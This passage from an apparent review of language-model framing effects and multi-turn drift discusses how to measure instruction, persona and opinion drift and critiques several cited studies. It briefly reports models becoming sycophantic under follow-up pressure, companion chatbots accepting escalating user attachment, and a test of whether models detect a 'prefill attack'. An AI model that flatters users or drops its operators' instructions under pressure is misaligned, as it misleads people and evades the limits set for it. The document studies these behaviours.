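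The size of the gap depended heavily on the wording of individual scenarios. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario, where the loss wording was that 400 people would die. Without that scenario, their gaps were at most 3 points. The researchers suggest that the models may recognise the famous disease problem or react to the mention of deaths, but they did not test either explanation. Paraphrases that kept the numbers and the frame also changed the gap. With no cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points between paraphrases, depending on the model, so a single paraphrase can give a misleading estimate.

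The comparison with people is weaker. In the same scenarios, 198 students opened cards one at a time and decided how many to read. When they opened at most one card, they chose the certain option in 69% of decisions with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. When they read more cards, there was no clear gap. But all the students saw the two gain scenarios first, then the two loss scenarios, which were on different topics, and they read fewer cards in the later scenarios. The difference could come from the topics, fatigue or the kind of student who reads more, so the study can't show that information protects people from framing effects.

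Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, because Ge and colleagues (2026) had found them largely insensitive to gain–loss wording in risky choices. But in the advice study by Zhang and colleagues, the reasoning model GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of groups. The results may differ because a model can calculate that two gambles have equal expected values, but can't calculate whether someone should invest in a friend's startup.

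### Reframing and returning within a conversation

Most of these experiments use a single question and answer. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts a new session for every trial, with memory off and no system instructions. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it can't show whether an early frame still affects the answer ten messages later, or whether a user can undo its effect by rephrasing the question.

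To study the first problem, a researcher can write a conversation in which a patient gives their symptoms, the costs of a treatment and the alternatives, and vary when the loss wording appears. It comes in the first message in one version and halfway through in another. In a third, the patient first gives the odds in standard form, the model makes a recommendation, and the patient then restates the odds as a chance of failure. All versions must have the same facts and number of turns.

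To find out whether the answer returns, the researcher states the odds three times and asks for a recommendation in a throwaway copy after each statement. In this invented example, G is gain wording, L is loss wording, and the numbers are the percentages of runs in which the model recommends the treatment:

| Sequence | After first statement | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, G, G | 70 | 70 | 70 |
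| G, L, G | 70 | 45 | 62 |
| L, L, L | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Switching to loss wording lowers the rate by 25 points, from 70% to 45%. Switching back recovers 17 of these points and leaves a carryover of 8. The G, G, G conversation is the right comparison because repeating the odds might affect the answer even when the wording stays the same. The researcher should also run L, G, L, since an effect may fade in one direction but not the other.

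The remaining 8 points might not come from the loss wording. The history contains both the chance of success and the chance of failure after G, L, G, but only the chance of success after G, G, G. Replacing the middle statement with the standard form would test whether this matters. If the rate still ends at 62%, seeing both numbers is enough to explain the difference.

If the model has already recommended the treatment in the main conversation, that recommendation may also make its answer less likely to change. The researcher can compare a branch that keeps the recommendation with one that replaces it with "Noted". If loss wording changes the answer a little in the first branch and a lot in the second, that would suggest that the earlier recommendation is reducing the effect of the wording.

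A researcher can conclude that the answer has returned only if the whole confidence interval for the carryover lies within a range chosen in advance as too small to matter. If the carryover varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 points, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 140 items.

Yun and colleagues tested part of this design, with a user who kept up a positive or negative frame for four turns and never switched back. The effect of framing on agreement was 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 for single questions. The effect generally grew over the conversation, though not in GPT-5.1 or HuatuoGPT-o1 8B. But the later messages also added a friend's experience and online testimonials, and the last one thanked the model for advice it may not have given. The growth could therefore come from new claims or social pressure as well as from the repeated frame.

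In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), the model answers a question, and the researchers then send several rounds of follow-ups, recording accuracy and changed answers after each one. The follow-ups are meant to provoke sycophancy, so they test resistance to pressure more than sensitivity to neutral rewording. The rejected proposals that Chen and colleagues studied do return to the original task, but they temporarily change the task itself.

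An experiment by Dubois and colleagues comes closer to testing whether rewording can undo an earlier frame. In one condition, the model rewrote the user's opinion as a question and then answered it, with the original opinion still in the context. In the other, a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. On the log-odds scale of their statistical model, sycophancy fell from 1.13 without rewriting to 0.16 in the first condition and −0.55 in the second, so rewriting in the same context achieved about 58% of the larger reduction. The rest may be due to the opinion that remained in the context, but the answering model also had to do the rewriting in the first condition and not in the second. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same model answer the same rewritten question in two branches, with the original opinion deleted from only one.

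## Drift: how to define and measure change over many turns

A company instructs its chat assistant to keep every answer to 100 words or fewer. A user asks two complicated questions about mortgages, which the assistant answers at length, and then asks what inflation is. The reply has 150 words. Seventeen messages later, the user asks what inflation is again, and the reply again has 150 words. Whether the assistant has drifted depends on what we compare the last reply with:

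| Reference | Length | The last reply, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first answer to the question | 150 words | No change |
| Its fresh-context answer, with only the company's instruction before it | 90 words | 60 words longer |
| The written instruction | 100 words at most | 50 words over the limit |
| Another model's answer to the same history | 145 words | 5 words longer |

The assistant broke the instruction both times, and the fresh-context answer shows that the conversation had already lengthened its replies before the first measurement. Using the assistant's own first answer as the reference hides both problems and makes it look perfectly stable. The other model wrote almost as much, perhaps because the long answers about mortgages affected it the same way.

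Developers usually care most about whether the assistant follows their instructions. They may not have given any about opinions, so drift in opinions is better measured against the answer the model gives in a fresh context. When nobody has defined a good reply, another model's reply can serve as the reference, but the two models may have differed from the start.

The first answer is an easy baseline to collect, but it can mislead. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) used a questionnaire about ADHD symptoms to track how models played an assigned character over 28 turns, and measured change from the first checkpoint. The study acknowledges that this measures stability, not faithfulness to the character. If a model plays the character badly from the start, a method for preventing drift may preserve the mistake.

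### Controls for other explanations

A change in the model's answers can also come from noise, the length of the conversation, a change of topic or good arguments. Suppose that a model supports a tax on sugary drinks in 60% of fresh-context runs, and in 85% after 20 messages in which a user argues for the tax. In this invented example, the researcher also runs three control conditions, all ending with the same question:

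| Before the final question | Support | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | Baseline |
| The same question, asked once | 62% | Noise and the effect of asking twice |
| 20 messages about gardening | 66% | Length and loss of early text |
| 20 messages with equally good arguments on both sides | 72% | Justified updating |
| 20 messages with arguments for the tax | 85% | The original conversation |

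Asking twice makes little difference, and a long conversation on any topic raises support by 6 points. Balanced arguments raise support by 12 points, which the arguments can't justify because they should cancel out. Support is another 13 points higher after the one-sided conversations than after the balanced ones, and this difference may be a reasonable response to the arguments or an excessive one.

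Balanced arguments are hard to write, so people have to check that the two sides are equally strong. Each side should also come last equally often. Using the same final question throughout prevents a change of topic from looking like drift, since replies about gardening differ from replies about tax.

Adding unrelated talk to a conversation can't show whether a model drifts because the conversation is long or because early text is no longer available to it, since the added talk may push an instruction out of the context window. Researchers with API access can count tokens to check that the instruction still fits. If it fits, but the model follows it again only after someone repeats it, the instruction had lost influence while still in the history.

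The easiest control is to ask the same questions again with nothing in between. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave eight models a 44-question personality test before and after describing events in the lives of the characters they were playing. When the models retook the test without an event, their scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The events changed the scores by more than this in all eight models, so noise can't explain the whole change.

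*BayesBench* (2026) includes a comparison that helps distinguish drift from justified updating. A model judges whether someone was in the wrong in a social dispute as the details arrive one at a time. In one version, the model's scripted reply to each detail is "Noted". In the other, it discusses the details with a simulated user. Both versions use the same details, so if the verdicts differ, the discussion itself probably had an effect, unless the simulated user changed the details when relaying them.

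### The shape of drift over time

Measurements at the start and end of a conversation show how far an answer moved, but not how it got there. Let d(t) be the difference from the reference after t turns, and suppose that

d(t + 1) = 0.7 d(t) + 0.06

Each turn keeps 70% of the existing difference and adds 0.06. Starting from 0, the difference is 0.06 after one turn, 0.102 after two and 0.194 after ten. It approaches a plateau at 0.2, where the 30% lost each turn equals the 0.06 added. A conversation that starts with a difference of 0.5 falls toward the same level.

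If each turn kept the whole difference, the difference would grow steadily, reaching 0.6 after ten turns and 1.2 after twenty. If each turn kept 90%, it would eventually level off at 0.6. These two patterns can be hard to tell apart in a short conversation, because in the second case the difference would be 0.34 after eight turns and still rising.

An answer can also wander at random, moving a little in either direction each turn with no tendency to return. If a typical step is 0.02, the typical distance from the start after 25 turns is 0.02 × √25 = 0.10. These movements cancel out in the average over many conversations, so researchers need to look at the spread as well.

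The fourth shape is a sudden switch, as when a model refuses a request for nine turns and agrees at the tenth. Averaging across conversations can hide this too. Suppose every conversation starts at 0 and has a 30% chance at each turn of jumping to 0.2 and staying there. The average is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.7ᵗ), exactly the curve the plateau rule produces, although no conversation changes gradually. Plotting individual conversations would reveal the jumps, and researchers can then edit the history to look for the turns that caused them.

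### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a limited level, which reminders can lower. They say it was usually expected to keep growing with each turn. Earlier studies of fading instructions include *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by Li and colleagues (2024) and work by Mehri and colleagues (2025), who reported that even capable models struggled to keep to an assigned goal as conversations went on.

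Their reference is GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation as the model under test. At each turn, they compare the two models' token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(t) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Here, q is the test model's distribution, p is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens y. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the test model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and GPT-4.1 gives it 0.5, with "no" as the only alternative, the divergence is 0.37. If GPT-4.1 instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 5.9. The Llama and GPT models divide text into different tokens, so D also depends on how researchers match the tokens.

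The proposed rule for how D changes is

D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η − δ

where g is the systematic change at the current level, η is random variation and δ is the effect of any reminder. Drift levels off where the average change is zero. The example with 0.7 and 0.06 is a simple case of this rule, with g(d) = 0.06 − 0.3d.

Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under a system instruction that required three bullet points, a formal academic tone and a word count within a fixed range. The user kept making requests that conflicted with the instruction, such as asking for a personal anecdote. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a 130-word limit twice, with 170 and 160 words, and returned to 125 after a reminder.

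The second task came from τ-bench, in which a model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight, who talks to an airline's or shop's assistant. The researchers measured drift in the simulated customer. In one condition, they repeated the goal to it at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 graded how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, from 1 to 5. Averaged over all turns, the results were:

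| Model playing the customer | Divergence: no reminders → reminders | Grade: no reminders → reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

Without reminders, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones, and sometimes fell. This is evidence against rapid, steady growth in these tasks, but it doesn't necessarily show that drift leveled off. Two different models give different probabilities even at the first turn, so a divergence that starts near 6 and stays there may only measure the ordinary difference between the models rather than drift.

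To estimate where divergence settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

and calculated the plateau as −a / b. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls high divergence back down. But pure noise gives a negative b as well. If each turn's divergence is an independent draw around an average of 15, an unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one. The expected change is 15 − D(t), which makes b equal to −1. The estimates for Llama 3.1 70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, almost exactly what noise would produce.

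For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the fitted slope b was −2.44. With that slope, each deviation from the plateau would reverse direction and grow by 44% at the next turn, so divergence would never settle. Eight turns give only seven changes per conversation, which is very few for estimating a slope. A better test would be to shuffle the turns within each conversation and refit the line. If the slope stayed the same, the order of the turns would provide no evidence of a pull toward the plateau.

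The evidence on reminders is also mixed. The estimated plateau fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper describes a consistent fall. In another of its comparisons, these two models have divergences below 0.5 and grades above 4, which are hard to reconcile with the τ-bench results. The τ-bench grades are better evidence that reminders help, since they rose for all three models. However, the experiment had no control message of equal length at turns 4 and 7, so part of the improvement could come from the interruption rather than the reminder's content.

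### Stated views and actions after a debate or a book

Geng and colleagues used the fresh-context answer as their reference. They asked a model a question, gave it a task and then asked the question again. The tasks were:

- **Debate:** two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or disagreed about whether to answer a potentially unsafe query.
- **Persuasion:** one model tried to change another's view over ten rounds with an assigned technique, such as giving facts or encouraging empathy.
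- **Reading:** a model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing.
- **Research:** a model searched for material on similar subjects and wrote a report.

The debate and persuasion tasks used 30 dilemmas and 30 safety queries, with three runs for each pair of models. After reading or research, the models answered 51 political survey questions. The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. GPT-5-mini judged which position each choice implied. The table shows the percentage of stated views and actions that changed:

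| Model | Debate: views / actions | Reading: views / actions | Research: views / actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

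Persuasion with facts changed GPT-5's stated view in 72.7% of cases, even more often than debate did. In a test with two to ten rounds of persuasion, stated views changed early, while actions changed more as the conversation went on. A researcher who checked only stated views might conclude that drift had stopped even though the model's actions were still changing.

After a debate, GPT-5's views changed more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its views. Part of the gap between views and actions may come from how they were measured. Choosing a tool involves more steps than choosing "support" or "oppose", and GPT-5-mini may misjudge what the choice of tool implies. GPT-5's actions changed in 40% to 44% of cases whichever persuasion technique the other model used, which might happen if many of the changes were noise. But noise wouldn't explain why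 actions changed more in longer conversations.

A re-asking control would help settle this, but the main text of the paper reports none. The control matters because the percentages count changes in both directions. If a model supports a policy in 90% of runs and opposes it in 10%, the noise floor is 18%, which is more than most of the changes after reading. The true noise floor may be much lower, since models often give nearly the same answer every time, but we can't tell from these results.

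The missing control matters more because the researchers selected safety queries that one model accepted and another refused. If a model's first answer was unusual for that model, a second attempt would often give a different answer even without a debate.

There is still good evidence that the tasks had some effect. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, emphasises that models moved toward the politics of the texts they were given, whether conservative or progressive. Noise alone would not produce this pattern. In the persuasion experiments, how much stated views changed also depended on the technique.

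The study also has no condition with unrelated text of equal length in its main results. In one follow-up test, the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question in six of the works. Even with 200 sentences blanked out, 90% of Grok 4's views on ten selected questions changed after the conservative works, the same rate as with the full text. Geng and colleagues attribute the change to the broader framing of the works. If they are right, unrelated text should have little effect, but if length is responsible, it might change Grok 4's answers too.

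### When raters disagree about drift

Counting words is easy, but many researchers want to know whether a model has become less safe, more affectionate or less faithful to a character. Measuring these changes takes judgement, and researchers usually use another model as the judge.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) combined two ways of judging an assigned character. In 3,952 conversations, a model played a student with a particular ADHD profile. After turns 3, 6 and 9, the model filled in a questionnaire about the student's symptoms in a throwaway copy of the conversation. Three other models, which did not see the character's description, rated the student's symptoms from the preceding three turns. If the questionnaire answers stayed the same while the other models' ratings changed, the model would still be describing the character consistently but no longer playing it in the same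 way.

Drift is a particular concern in AI companions, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that existing audits of these products score reactions to prepared crisis messages and miss what governs longer conversations. *CoMPASS* (2026) studies one way these conversations can change. A simulated user shows slight attachment, the model accepts it, and the user goes a little further in the next message. By the end, the model may accept a kind of relationship it would have rejected at the start.

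The study ran 800 conversations with eight models, using four types of user and five patterns of escalation, including a control. Two judge models ranked the replies similarly, with correlations as high as 0.80, but used the scoring scale differently. Suppose one judge gives three models scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. The judges rank the models in the same order, but if a score of 4 or more counts as harmful, the first judge finds none of them harmful and the second finds all three harmful. A high rank correlation is therefore enough for comparing models but not for deciding how much any of them drifted.

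Language models vary widely in how well they agree with people about which turns show drift. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), human annotators and a language model labelled the same set of the assistant's turns. The annotators labelled 30 turns as drift, and the model labelled 15 of those and no others. A study that relied on the model would have found half as much drift as the annotators did.

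Some forms of drift are also hard to define well enough for raters to agree. On the usual scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly chance agreement. Annotators for *ConvoDrift* (2026) reached 0.76 on changes in tone. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, raters prompted to act as expert clinicians reached only 0.03 to 0.05 when they scored single turns for safety and suitability, and the researchers withdrew those ratings. Judging from a single turn whether a reply is safe for someone in distress is probably much harder than noticing that a conversation has become less formal.

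The choice of judge model can matter even after researchers check it against people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of values in simulated societies of models, compared two judge models with two human annotators on 40 conversations. Agreement with the humans was 0.41 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.10 for GPT-5.2, so the researchers kept Gemini. But Gemini's agreement was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other, who came from a different cultural background. Its ratings of value drift therefore partly reflect one person's understanding of the values, and with different annotators the researchers might have chosen a different judge.

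## Which part of the history causes the change

An assistant with a 100-word limit writes 150 words about inflation after giving two long answers about mortgages. Several things in the history could have made the reply longer. The user's questions were complicated, the assistant's own answers were long, and the instruction with the limit is now far from the end of the text. The product may also have sent the mortgage questions to a different model. To find the cause, a researcher can edit one of these things in a copy of the transcript and have the model write the last reply again:

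| Possible cause | Edit | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | Replace the complicated questions with simple ones | The assistant's replies, which the researcher scripts |
| The model's own replies | Replace each one with "Acknowledged" | The user's messages |
| Length | Add text that has nothing to do with the task | Everything said about the task |
| Position | Move the mortgage questions and answers to an earlier or later turn | All of the text |
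| Who wrote the replies | Have another model answer the mortgage questions | The user's messages and, ideally, the content and length of the answers |

Most of these edits change more than one thing, so researchers often need a second edit to separate the effects. For example, replacing an explanation of mortgages with "Acknowledged" removes the answer's content and also makes the answer much shorter.

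### The user's messages and the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) edited real conversations between people and chat assistants in several ways. Four models wrote new replies from each edited history, and GPT-5 compared these with replies written from the full history.

Deleting the whole history made the replies much worse. Keeping the user's messages and replacing the assistant's replies with a placeholder lowered quality only modestly, so the user's messages must have contained much of the useful information. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it in full. But 36.4% of the later messages made sense without any history, so the history could help less often than in a task whose instructions are spread over several messages.

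Earlier replies can also make later ones worse. In one conversation, a user asked for a program that used one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug in the new program. A judge model found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2.

To test whether length alone was responsible, Huang and colleagues took 96 of these replies and replaced everything the assistant had said before them with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found none of the original problems in the replies the model then wrote. However, a model can't copy a setting from a program that is no longer in its history, so this result was close to guaranteed. The researchers had also picked the 96 replies because the judge had found a problem in them, and the main text reports no reruns with the history unchanged,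 so some of the problems might have disappeared anyway.

### Replaying conversations without the model's replies

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* uses tasks that a program can score, taken from Laban and Hayashi's split instructions. Five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) first completed the conversations with a simulated user. The researchers then sent the same user messages again, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final reply.

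Across 2,973 pairs of original and edited conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

This average is small because it combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on software commands and lowered them by 0.133 on programming. Removing them also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 0.149, while the other four models improved. Perhaps the model can build on an early draft of a program, but an early software command is mostly a mistake that it repeats. The study doesn't test this explanation.

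On tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). These percentages make the edit look more helpful than it was, because there were fewer failures than successes to begin with. If the edit had no effect and results changed only by chance, we would expect equal numbers of changes in each direction, but 195 changes would be 33% of the failures and only 14.7% of the successes. The net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6% of the 1,924 conversations, is better evidence of a benefit.

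The researchers also tested whether the shorter history explained the gain. They chose ten conversations for each combination of model and task before seeing any results from this test, and 264 of those conversations were usable. In these, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each edited reply had as many words as the original. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with the long one.

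The best estimate is that shortening the history made almost no difference. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so the effect of length could still be larger than the 0.027 gain in the full set. A reply that repeats "Acknowledged" 200 times is also strange enough that it could have its own effect. Using several kinds of filler would show whether the result depends on this one.

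### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing all the replies at once can't show which of them mattered, so the researchers looked for conversations in which a model failed a task that it solved when given everything in one message. For tasks with graded scores, they looked for a drop of at least 0.10. They found 977 such conversations and selected 237, with up to eight for each combination of model and task.

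In each conversation, the researchers replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and had the model regenerate all its later replies. They did this separately for each reply before the last, which gave about six edits per conversation. At least one edit raised the score in 63.7% of the conversations. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. How close the edited reply was to the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

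Some failed conversations would succeed if rerun with nothing changed, so researchers can't conclude that an earlier reply caused 63.7% of the failures. If a model solves a task in 60% of runs, and a researcher reruns a conversation in which it failed, it will succeed 60% of the time. This is regression to the mean, which also makes promising pilot results shrink when researchers repeat them.

Making six edits gives each conversation six chances to improve. Even if each new run has only a 10% chance of success, at least one of six independent runs will succeed in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶). In the study's right-or-wrong tasks, at least one edit produced a success in 76 of 157 conversations, or 48.4%. In the tasks with graded scores, at least one edit helped in 75 of 80 conversations, but even a slight change in wording can raise those scores.

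A repeatability test provides some evidence that the effects were not pure luck. The researchers took 60 conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more at temperature 0. In 43 of the 60 (71.7%), the edit had the same kind of effect (help, harm or no change) in all three runs. If each success had been an independent 10% chance, successes would rarely have repeated.

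But agreement between runs of the edited conversation doesn't show that the content of the removed reply mattered. At temperature 0, any small change to the text might send the model down a different path, and it may then follow that path nearly every time. A researcher can check this by running three versions of each failed conversation equally often:

- **Unchanged:** the same history, run again from the same turn. The study reports no such reruns.
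- **Paraphrased:** the chosen reply in different words with the same meaning.
- **Neutral:** the chosen reply replaced with "Acknowledged".

If the model succeeds in 20% of unchanged runs, 22% of paraphrased runs and 35% of neutral runs, then removing the content adds about 13 points over paraphrasing it. Comparing the neutral runs with the original failure would overstate the gain as 35 points. The average over all 2,973 conversations avoids this problem because the researchers did not select them for having failed.

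### Past errors and past verdicts

Another way to separate content from length is to keep the number of turns fixed and change what they contain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect disappears when models reason before they answer. The same paper cites evidence that length alone can lower performance, even when the added text is blank space.

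Correct answers can affect later ones too. To save money, companies sometimes have a model judge many items in one conversation, and Temkit tested whether earlier verdicts influence the next one. The models judged, yes or no, whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either in a fresh context or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Twelve models answered ten times in each condition, for a total of 84,088 calls.

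For each item, Temkit calculated

bias score = p(target answer | history) − p(target answer | fresh context)

where the target answer is "yes" after mostly-yes histories and "no" after the other two kinds. The average score was −0.054, which the paper describes as a shift of about five points toward "no". It also says that the models conformed to their earlier verdicts.

The paper's own numbers seem to contradict this reading. After mostly-no histories the average score was −0.113, and by the formula this means that "no" became 11.3 points less common. Here are the three averages converted into changes in the rate of "yes":

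| Earlier verdicts | Bias score | Change in "yes" from a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

The paper's examples match the table. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten fresh runs and accepted them in all ten runs after a mostly-no history, and the paper gives each comment a score of −1.00. In a separate test of token probabilities, both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories raised the probability of "yes" for the two models tested. The results suggest that any history of verdicts made "yes" more likely, with a smaller rise when the earlier verdicts were mostly "yes". The five-point figure averages changes in "yes" with changes in "no", so it doesn't measure a shift in either direction. Temkit is the study's only author but has published the data and code, so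 others can check the direction of the effect.

The shift did not grow between 5 and 50 turns, though not every measurement followed this pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "yes" was higher after 50 turns than after 5, by 0.04 with mostly-no histories and by 0.13 with mostly-yes ones. The study has no histories of one to four turns, so it can't show how quickly the effect appears.

To test whether any long history would have the same effect, Temkit replaced 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 factual questions and their answers, such as what the capital of France is. The score on the code items moved from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore seems to depend on earlier verdicts. But a question about a capital city is probably much shorter than a code sample, so length could explain part of the difference.

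Temkit also tested position by placing five mostly-no turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and the paper concludes that position doesn't matter. However, the other 45 turns were evenly split verdicts, and a history of 50 evenly split verdicts gave an average score of about −0.38 for the same two models and items. So the five mostly-no turns may have had no effect in any position. A better test would surround them with factual questions, which shift the answers much less.

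The history mattered more when a model was uncertain. Where its ten fresh answers were closely divided, the average score was −0.135, compared with −0.041 where all ten agreed. We would expect this if histories shift the log-odds by similar amounts, because the same shift changes a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

Unreadable replies make the size of the effect uncertain. Temkit reports a standardised effect (the average score divided by its standard deviation) of −0.17. It would have been −0.025 if every unreadable reply had counted against the effect, and −0.32 if every one had counted in its favour. The effect is negative in both cases, but close to zero in the first.

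### When another model wrote the earlier replies

A product may switch models mid-conversation because of an upgrade or a fault, or to save money. The new model has to continue from replies it did not write. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and its successor wrote the last one. The researchers compared the successor's score with the score it got when it had written all the earlier replies itself.

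The study used 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and only the last answer counts. In Multi-IF, each of three user messages adds instructions that a program can check, such as a required keyword. Of the 72 possible switches between different models, 16 had a statistically significant effect in CoQA and 18 in Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four in each. In Multi-IF, the effects ranged from a loss of about 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

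Khraishi and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of each switch from the two models involved:

change(A → B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

Here, μ is the average effect of switching, α(A) is the influence of the model that wrote the earlier replies, β(B) is how the successor responds to other models' replies, and ε is whatever remains for that pair. For switches left out of the fit, the equation explained 70% of the variation in CoQA and 74% in Multi-IF. A company could therefore estimate the effects of many switches from a few numbers per model, though the estimates would be inaccurate for some pairs. For example, the equation predicted that GPT-5-nano would gain 10.4 points on Multi-IF after replies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gained 6.1.

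Part of this fit may come from how the researchers calculated the changes. All eight changes for a successor use the same baseline, its score after its own replies. If that score is low by chance, the successor will appear to benefit from every other model's replies, and β(B) will include the error. GPT-5-nano scored 33.3% after its own replies and 6 to 13 points higher after other models' replies. It gained 12 points even after replies by Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored only 34.3% on its own. Running the baseline a second time would show how much of this pattern was due to chance.

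The Multi-IF score also depends on how well the first model followed the earlier instructions, as the researchers acknowledge. A switch can therefore raise the score even if it doesn't improve the last reply. The CoQA effects are easier to interpret but smaller, at most about 4.5 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap.

Neither test isolates authorship, because two models' replies also differ in accuracy, length and format. A researcher could use only cases in which both models gave the same answers, and have the successor rewrite the other model's replies in its own style. If the switching effect disappears after the rewriting, style was probably responsible. If it remains, a difference in content is the more likely cause.

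A model may also react to signs that it did not write its earlier turns. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained to act as assistants recognise their own text and respond to it differently. When Huang and colleagues filled the history with unrelated passages, GPT-5.2 once apologised for its earlier replies and called them "unrelated garbage text". So an edit can change the next reply by adding text that seems out of place, as well as by removing the original content.

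Researchers can ask the model, in a throwaway copy of the conversation, whether its earlier replies were edited. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models whether someone inserted text into their earlier replies. One version of the question describes a "prefill attack", while another asks only whether the model wrote every word itself. Because the first version may make a model suspicious, researchers should ask the same question about unedited conversations and compare how often the model reports inserted text in each case.

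### What the user would have said instead

In all of these experiments, the user's messages stay the same whatever the assistant says, but a real user would react to its replies. If the model answers "three hours" before the user has mentioned that the snowballs melt, the user may reply, "No, some of them melt." If it asks for more information instead, the user may explain the melting rate in full. Removing the early answer from a recorded conversation therefore leaves the user objecting to an answer that is no longer there.

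An earlier reply can have a direct effect on the last one, because the model reads it again, and a user-mediated effect, because it changes what the user writes next. Replay measures only the direct effect, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* makes clear. The user-mediated effect could be larger or smaller than the direct one, and it could go in the opposite direction. For example, an early mistake may mislead the model but also prompt the user to correct it.

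To measure both effects, a researcher can randomly assign people to see one of two assistant replies, such as an early guess or a request for more information. Each person writes the next message. The researcher then places every message after both versions of the reply and runs the model several times on each history. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentages of correct final answers:

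| Assistant's earlier reply | Messages from people who saw the guess | Messages from people who saw the request |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50 | 58 |
| Request | 56 | 70 |

If Y(a, u) is the success rate with earlier reply a and messages from people who saw reply u, then

total effect = Y(request, request) − Y(guess, guess) = 70 − 50 = 20

direct effect = Y(request, guess) − Y(guess, guess) = 56 − 50 = 6

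user-mediated effect = Y(request, request) − Y(request, guess) = 70 − 56 = 14

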